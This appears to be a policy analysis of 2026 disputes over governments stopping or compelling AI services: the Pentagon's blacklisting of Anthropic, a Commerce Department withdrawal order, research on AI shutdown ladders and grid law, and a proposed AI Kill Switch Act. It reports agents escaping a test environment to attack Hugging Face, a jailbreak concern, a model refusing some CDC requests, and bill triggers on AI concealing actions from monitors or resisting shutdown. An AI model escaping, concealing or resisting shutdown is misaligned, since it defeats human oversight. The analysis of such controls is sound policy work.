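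GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is a precedent for a government giving up its power to disrupt a service. The US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. That commitment is believable because it takes the ability away. Nobody has proposed an equivalent for sanctions, and a government could hardly give up the power to forbid its own companies to trade.

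European governments are already moving some of their work off American software. The Soufan Center's *Europe Technological Decoupling* (2026) reports that France has tried to restrict civil servants' use of certain American video-call and collaboration tools, and that Austria's defence ministry has switched to open-source office software. The Netherlands is testing a replacement for Microsoft's software and expects a first release at the end of 2027, according to Haslam's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* (2026). The Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which usually takes more than a year for a law of this size, but the ICC's suppliers have to decide by spring.

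## Two disputes of 2026 between the US government and Anthropic

In most of the earlier cases, a government pressured a vendor in order to reach one of its customers. In 2026 the US government twice clashed with a vendor, Anthropic, over the vendor's own products. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply its AI model Claude without two limits on how the military could use it. Anthropic refused, and the dispute was still in the courts in late November. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to withdraw two newer models from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off that evening, and the order lasted eighteen days.

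### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model.

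In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

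On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei and gave him until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus threatening either to blacklist Anthropic because Claude was a danger to the armed forces or to compel its supply because it was essential to them.

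Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies blocked Claude the same day, though the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace it.

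The pressure on Anthropic's other customers mattered far more to the company than its Pentagon contract. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the designation, and the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government that buys from thousands of contractors can use them to put pressure on a supplier, even as it stops using that supplier's product.

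### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude

The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

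In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared, because once Claude is running on classified systems, the company has no access to it, cannot see how the military uses it, and has no technical means to disable or change it.

In California the government didn't dispute that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic can't patch it the way CrowdStrike patched Windows computers. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government said instead that it feared Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it.

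That possibility is harder to dismiss. The Polish train with the date trigger showed that a maker can plant a fault long before it takes effect, and tests of a model's answers could miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But this worry applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also pointed out that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of refusing them in public, which is a good argument against sabotage in particular.

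An ordinary refusal is a more likely problem than sabotage. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and nobody showed that Anthropic had introduced the restrictions out of malice or carelessness. Training can therefore limit what a customer gets from a model long after the developer has lost all contact with the model.

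The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, relied on Anthropic's influence over new versions of its AI models, which it shapes through training. The judges said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic's power was therefore closer to a robot vendor's power to withhold updates than to a kill switch. Anthropic couldn't stop an operation already under way, but it could decide what the next model would do, and the Pentagon would eventually want that model.

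### Four rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of the procurement code, which Congress passed in 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit can review its use.

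| Date in 2026 | Court | Subject | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Section 3252 designation and the wider federal ban | Blocked both for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 designation | Refused to pause it |
| 27 August | California district court | Section 3252 designation and the wider federal ban | Found for Anthropic on nearly all claims |
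| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 designation | Upheld it by two votes to one |

After the rulings of March and April, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but was shut out of Pentagon work. Even the March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But the court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

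In August the California judge, Rita Lin, concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found little sign that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

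The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. It read section 4713 to mean that a company creates a supply-chain risk if it may "manipulate" a product to deny the government some function. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

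Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* by arguing that it can't plan properly if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. That is a sensible reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth had to forbid contractors to do even unrelated business with Anthropic. The September ruling upheld the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which still gives the Pentagon strong leverage over any supplier that wants to reserve rights. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the supplier may write those rights into a contract, but the Pentagon can treat an attempt to enforce them as a security risk.

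On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. In the meantime, the section 4713 exclusion stays in force. The California judgment protects Anthropic against the wider ban, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

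### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that its main provision contains two rather different powers. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote this the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

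The government can require a company to fill its orders first. This power is well established and agencies use it regularly, but it only gets them the same product as other buyers, faster. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way in the 1950s. Courts have hardly tested the limits of this broader power.

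Whether the government could use the act to get what the Pentagon actually demanded, Claude without the contractual limits, depends on what counts as the product. The government could argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that the limits were part of what it sold and that it offered no customer Claude without them. Under the act's regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side was certain to win but that the broad wording on allocation slightly favoured the government.

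An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that the act would need to clearly authorize forcing companies to make things they don't ordinarily make. The government could reply that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech if courts treat training decisions as editorial choices, which is an open question.

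The legal difficulty roughly tracks the technical difficulty. The limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance were only written terms, so the Pentagon mainly needed permission to use the Claude models already on its systems for those purposes. It would have needed Anthropic's engineers only if the models refused the work.

Defying an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. He thought Hegseth might not need to win in court, since the threat alone could change a company's behaviour. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well. Anthropic ignored both of Hegseth's threats, and he carried out only the one to blacklist it. That made the other threat less believable, because the government would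 have had trouble arguing in court that national defence depended on a company it had just called a security risk.

### Whether a government could take over an AI laboratory

A government that can't compel a company to train the model it wants might consider taking the company over. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who worked for several years on the technical side of a leading lab, argues that a takeover would ruin the company.

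A new owner can run a steel mill by following a known recipe. According to this argument, the best AI models have no such recipe, and much of what a laboratory knows is in the heads of a few researchers who couldn't write it all down. They can easily leave, because California companies can't stop staff from joining a competitor. Many are already rich enough that higher pay wouldn't keep them, and some chose their employer for its principles.

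In the scenario that follows, the government forces a laboratory to retrain a model. Staff stop working late, and within weeks three or four important researchers resign. The company reorganises to cover for them, which slows everyone else. Investors worry about political interference and pay less for its shares, while the company still owes enormous sums for computing power. The government then rescues it with loans and demands board seats, reports and security clearances. These demands slow the company further, and the state ends up controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind its rivals.

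The specifics are invented, but some evidence supports the reasoning. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but had not regained a place among the best laboratories when the essay appeared. Anthropic began when senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. Similarly, Saatchi and Saatchi's shareholders lost clients when the chairman left and took them with him.

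How much this would deter a government depends on how long it needs the laboratory. Suppose a laboratory that stayed among the best would be worth 100 a year to the state, and a seized model loses half its value each year without the researchers who could build its successor. The state would lose nothing in the first year, but over three years it would get 100 + 50 + 25 = 175 out of a possible 300, or 58 per cent, and over ten years about 20 per cent. A government at war might settle for one year of full value. A government that only wanted to shut the laboratory down wouldn't need the researchers.

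Investors have so far been calmer than in the scenario. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, less than three months after the designation. But the events of 2026 have tested only the mildest part of the argument, because the California court had blocked the broadest measures before the funding round and nobody had made Anthropic's researchers train a model they objected to.

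The researchers would also need somewhere else to work if they quit. If the government took over one laboratory, they could join a competitor nearby, but if it took over every laboratory, they would have to leave the country or the field. Many are foreigners on visas, and the government could make renewal depend on where they work.

The essay itself raises a more serious objection, because laboratories are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can't function under government pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated work looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have decades of practice dealing with. A government could therefore wait until the staff's departure no longer mattered. Automation would remove a human check here, as it does in a factory. AI has taken over more of the laboratories'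 work since the essay appeared, so the argument from know-how is probably weaker now than in early 2026.

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse and gave a smaller group access to Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a specific leading AI model.

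A provider can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but not what nationality the user is. Many requests reach the model through other companies' software, and a single corporate account may serve employees of dozens of nationalities. According to ICTbusiness' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*, Anthropic could not be sure of excluding every foreigner without verifying every user. It therefore turned the models off for Americans too.

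The government said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards). Its letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a technique in which a user asks Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

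Anthropic objected that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on its account of the evidence. Its complaint about the process is easier to accept, because a company can't fix a fault that nobody has described to it in detail.

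On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its leading models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic had already done some of this, having tested Fable's safeguards with the US government before launch. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The government then secured the withdrawal with an order.

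### Users and governments abroad

Foreign customers lost access for longer than some American ones, because the partial restoration of 26 June covered only federal agencies and companies based in the United States. The order made no exception for British users, even though Britain is an ally and its AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, which limited the damage. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies were most exposed if their software automatically adopted the newest model. The robot factory's line would have stopped that evening if its inspection system had moved to Fable 5 by itself, but would have kept running if the system had stayed on Opus 4.8. An operator can protect itself inexpensively against an order aimed at one model by keeping the previous version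 tested and ready, but this would not help against an order aimed at the whole company.

Abroad, the shutdown strengthened arguments that people were already making. Woodward, Rogoyski and Chavez all drew on it for their proposals. The European Commission presented its proposals against foreign kill switches in the same month, but the order can't have prompted them, because officials need far longer than a month to draft a package of laws.

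### Stopping a service and compelling one

| | Pentagon dispute | June order |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Claude without two limits on its use | Two models kept from foreign nationals |
| Means | Blacklisting, after a threat to compel supply | Export controls |
| Where the models ran | On systems of the Pentagon and its contractors | On services that Anthropic could switch off |
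| Anthropic's response | Refused, then sued | Complied, then negotiated |
| Outcome | Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon's business | Access returned within eighteen days, with more government testing |

A company can obey an order to stop by taking a single action, and officials can see immediately whether it has complied. Obeying an order to train a different model takes months of skilled work from people who may think the work is wrong, and officials would struggle to tell a half-hearted effort from a hard technical problem. Governments will therefore probably find it much easier to halt an AI service than to get one on their own terms.

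The two disputes are weaker evidence for that than they first appear. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic but never tried, so the litigation concerned a punishment for refusing. Civilian agencies also stopped using Claude within hours or days of the president's order in February, and the California court did not reverse that until a month later. Anthropic might have won a case against the June order too, but customers would have been without the models while the judges considered it.

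The June order worked so quickly because customers did not have the model's weights. They used a service that Anthropic could close, and Anthropic had to obey American law. A foreign company with a licensed copy of Fable on its own chips could have kept running it, though without new versions or support. Having the weights would have helped much less if the chips belonged to an American cloud company, because the US government could have ordered that company to stop serving foreign users. A customer with business in the United States might have turned off its own copy for fear of penalties.

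The Pentagon had much of this protection. Its Claude models ran where Anthropic couldn't access them, so it could plan to replace them over six months, even during a bitter dispute. But it didn't have Anthropic's next model. The US government could probably seize that model's weights and the chips to run them, because Anthropic and much of its computing power are in the United States. It would then depend on Anthropic's researchers for the model after that, at least until automation made them easier to replace.

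Both disputes might have ended differently with another company. A supplier that accepted "all lawful uses", as some of Anthropic's competitors reportedly did, would have had no reason to sue. In June, a provider that sold only to a few customers with verified staff could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. Anthropic was also preparing to go public that summer, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly.

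A government that can stop a service can also get some cooperation that it would find hard to compel. Anthropic offered federal testers more access after a shutdown of its best models that lasted less than three weeks, and Bove suggests that the risk of another shutdown would hang over its share sale. But the pressure had limits. In October, Anthropic was still in court over the blacklisting that followed its refusal to drop two restrictions on military use.

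## Studies of government power to shut down AI systems

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, but a government may one day need to stop an AI system whose developer refuses to act or no longer controls it. In autumn 2026 two American research groups studied how the US government could do that. Several members of Congress and the governor of California were already calling for AI companies to build kill switches.

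### Narrow and broad ways to stop a system

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), consider where someone could install similar systems for AI. They describe several levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and network connections through which it acts. Each level has at least one intervention owner, the party that can trigger a shutdown there.

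A switch at any level can be narrow or broad. A network's owner could block a single internet address or cut the connections between many addresses. A data centre's owner could disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broad action usually requires less knowledge of where the trouble is, but it does more damage to uninvolved people.

Suppose a criminal is attacking hospitals with the same hosted model that inspects parts at the car-parts factory. If the provider suspends the criminal's account, the factory is unaffected. If the provider withdraws the model, the attack ends, but the factory's line also stops unless an older version is ready to take over. If the data centre's operator shuts the building, companies that have never used the model lose service as well.

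Feldgoise and colleagues expect fairly narrow switches to work against a malicious customer of a commercial model. An AI agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge might require several broader switches, whose owners would have to coordinate. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who held that switch, how to contact them, and how to check that it had worked. The Commerce Department could answer most of these questions easily in June because it was dealing with one company that ran its own service, but officials would have much more to find out if an agent were running on rented machines.

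AI companies are trying to shorten the search by automating the response. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its emergency procedures and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports. A powerful AI system runs on many computers, so the company is combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computers they are using.

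Automatic shutdowns also make false alarms more disruptive. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000 as dangerous, which produces ten false alarms. If each alarm ends one session, customers will hardly notice, but if each one withdraws the whole model, the factory's line will stop ten times a day. Automatic action is therefore much easier to justify for narrow switches than for broad ones.

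### From monitoring to cutting the power

In a study for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six ordered steps. They place cutting the electricity last because it is the costliest and least precise response.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
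| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | There are many private parties to reach, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
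| 6. Cut the grid connection | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system also runs abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a moderately dangerous system running on machines that officials could identify. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extorting payments from them, while the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted model or the machines.

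The danger in the scenario is deliberately moderate. If an AI system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Officials facing a few hundred break-ins would be more likely to consult their lawyers first, so the state of the law would matter much more.

Licensed copies would protect the car-parts factory from a cut-off, but in this scenario they also prevent the developer from stopping a dangerous system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and harder to find than those that could have trained the model.

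Cutting the power becomes relevant only after the other steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons they might fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, its own controls may be compromised, or people may take too long to agree that the system is out of control. These failures should not be treated as independent, because a capable AI system might cause several of them at once or move to other computers before anyone acted.

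If each of the first five steps had a one-in-five chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail in about one emergency in 3,000. But all five might fail in nearly one emergency in five if whatever caused one step to fail usually caused the others to fail too. The common cause could be ordinary, such as a week of disagreement about whether there was an emergency.

The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback.

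### What electricity law allows

The obstacles to a quick power cut are mainly legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). American grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because of what it uses the electricity for. Legislators did not foresee that a building full of computers could harm people thousands of miles away without anyone directing it. Officials might eventually get a court order, but perhaps not in time.

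It is also unclear whether the federal government or the states would be in charge. On the traditional reading of the Federal Power Act, only the states may regulate retail sales of electricity. But Law360 reports that the US Energy Department believes the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can set standard terms for connecting data centres to the grid. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, called direct federal authority over a retail customer "a great intrusion on state authority". A federal order to disconnect a customer would almost certainly end up in court, given how controversial the terms of connection already are.

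Section 202(c) of the same act gives the Energy Department an emergency power over the grid, but the department has mostly used it to increase the supply of electricity. The department generally lets generators run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps (Spotlight PA, 2026). In May 2025, it ordered a Michigan utility, Consumers Energy, to halt the planned retirement of a power plant.

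During a heat wave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators to leave residents more power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). Grid operators told Spotlight PA that they had not yet needed to use this authority. The instruction is a fairly close precedent for a federal order that takes data centres off the grid, except that the department expected them to keep running.

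A determined president might be able to do more than the law clearly allows. *The President and the Power Grid*, in the Michigan Law Review, describes the order to the Michigan utility as part of presidents' growing assertion of power over the grid. If a president ordered a utility to disconnect a data centre, the utility might well comply at once and leave any legal dispute for later, as several agencies did when the president told them to stop using Claude. The Brown study is therefore better evidence of which powers officials can rely on than of what they could do without clear legal authority.

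### How data centres run without the grid

Most large data centres would keep running if they lost grid power. *Incident Review*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains how they switch to backup power. Batteries take over as soon as the voltage falls, but are meant to last only through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator has started. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts. The cooling equipment needs backup power too, because the computers can't run for long without cooling.

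Some data centres also count disturbances. If the voltage dips three times within a minute, for example, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a power line in Northern Virginia, and the line's automatic attempts to restart caused six dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Sixty data centres switched to backup generators, according to Quartz (2026). Together they had been drawing about 1,500 megawatts, and most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours.

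Data centres in the same region took about another 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid in February 2025, and about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in that part of the United States, calls the 2026 event the largest it has experienced. A conductor came loose from a high-voltage line, apparently because badly tightened bolts made a fitting overheat. The voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, which caused more of them to switch to their generators. They were back on the grid within 30 minutes, according to the electricity company's preliminary findings (Wharton 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*).

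These events are strong evidence that backup power can take over on a huge scale without warning. They are weaker evidence of how long it would last if a government cut the connection on purpose. In 2024 the data centres' own equipment disconnected them, and the grid remained available for them to reconnect at any time. After a deliberate cut-off, a site with two days of diesel could run for only two days unless more fuel was delivered.

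Officials could shorten the wait by persuading the operator to turn off the generators, but an operator willing to do that would presumably also turn off the servers, making the power cut unnecessary. If the operator refuses, the servers keep running until the generators stop. Grid disconnection is therefore least useful when the operator won't cooperate, which is the situation people propose it for.

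Some future data centres may have no grid connection to cut. By October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, according to *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). That is about thirty times the demand that left PJM's grid in July. Developers want these plants because grid connections take so long to get, but they may never build many of them. To shut down a site that had one, officials would have to stop the gas or send someone to turn off the generators.

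New reliability rules could help officials find large sites. FERC has ordered NERC to submit its first standards for data centres by the end of December 2026. Under NERC's draft rules, the owner and operator of a site that uses at least 50 megawatts and has a high-voltage connection would have to register. This would give officials a list of contacts, though it would leave out smaller sites and would not necessarily identify a tenant such as the firm in the Brown scenario. The same regulators are working on rules to keep data centres connected through brief disturbances, because suddenly losing such large loads disrupts the grid, but these rules would not stop data centres from having generators.

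### Physical attacks

Bombs and sabotage can stop a data centre without a court order, and they can destroy the backup generators along with the servers. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that such an attack could disrupt other infrastructure that depends on the site. It recommends setting minimum federal standards for the physical security of data centres and formally designating them as critical infrastructure. It also says that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so operators that lost a site would struggle to find spare capacity elsewhere. Recovery could take much longer than after the outages in Virginia, where the equipment was undamaged.

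A physical attack on a data centre suits a state that wants to deny computing power to an enemy much better than one that wants to collect a debt or win a concession. A vendor that has locked a system can offer to restore service, whereas a state that has bombed a data centre can only promise not to bomb another. An attack is also a very broad intervention, because it affects every tenant in the building.

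### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and the computing power used to develop it must be worth more than $100 million at market prices. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt. DHS would review these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, so the coverage could change.

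A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down completely. According to DW, it would do this by disabling or slowing technical processes, without a physical switch. Under the bill, DHS would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as moving a customer to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Either option could keep the car-parts factory's line running while the provider dealt with the newest version.

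DHS could issue an order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
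- loss of control, which includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary of homeland security would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

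A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For other violations, the limit is $2 million a day. A full year of the maximum fine would total $7.3 billion. A provider that earned more than that from the system that year would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. DHS would then have to rely on other pressure, such as a lawsuit or damage to the company's reputation. The bill lets DHS refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene, but that is the slow route that Colgan and colleagues describe.

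### Three cases the bill might have to handle

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The bill's text fits both incidents less well than the sponsors suggest, and it fits the Brown scenario worst.

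| Case | Is the company covered? | Is there a covered incident? | Can the company stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Open to dispute, because it began in a test | Probably |
| Anthropic's two models in June | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Brown scenario | The developer is, but the firm using the model probably isn't | Yes | The developer can't, but the firm can |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the attack on Hugging Face happened "during an internal evaluation". OpenAI could therefore claim the exception for structured testing. DHS could answer that the test legally ended when the agents attacked another company. A court would probably agree with DHS, but the dispute could take up the first days of an emergency.

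In June the government feared that hostile people could get around Fable's safeguards. The bill's four triggers mostly cover harm that has already happened or a system acting against its developer's wishes. DHS might argue that a model helping an intruder is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but this would stretch the definition to cover almost any misuse. The bill also would not prevent the government from using export controls again if the triggers proved inconvenient.

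In the Brown scenario, DHS could send an order to the developer, which has no control over the adapted model. The mid-sized firm could turn its machines off, but the bill probably doesn't cover it, because it is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the system. Nor does the bill cover the data centre's operator or the electricity company, unless they also sell AI on that scale. This supports Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

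The British steel law gives officials stronger enforcement powers than the American bill does, because it lets them enter a plant by force and run it themselves. The American bill lets DHS inspect a site to check whether a company has complied, but gives its officials no power to go in and turn the machines off.

### Copies and customers outside the provider's reach

The bill is unclear about licensed copies. It requires the ability to stop "a covered technology", and a copy on a customer's own chips is arguably still the developer's technology. If DHS took that view, developers would have to build a remote switch into every copy or stop licensing copies. Customers, including the Pentagon, would lose the protection from cut-offs that made a local copy valuable. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, citing the fear that the company might disable Claude, a few months before two members of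 Congress proposed requiring every large developer to have that ability.

If DHS took the opposite view, the bill would not cover systems like the one in the Brown scenario. A government can't give customers a copy that nobody else can stop and also keep the power to stop every dangerous copy. A government might reasonably choose differently for a model that inspects car parts and one built to break into computer networks, but the bill sets its threshold by cost and revenue instead of by what the model does.

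Foreign customers would gain little from the bill's procedures. An order to stop a hosted model would affect them wherever they were, as the June order did. They would get a warning if the provider could give one, but only the provider could ask DHS to reconsider or seek review in the D.C. Circuit, so the factory's owner would depend on the provider to challenge the order. The rules would still improve on the June order, because DHS would have to explain its decision to Congress and limit its action to what the incident required.

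### The arguments over a kill switch

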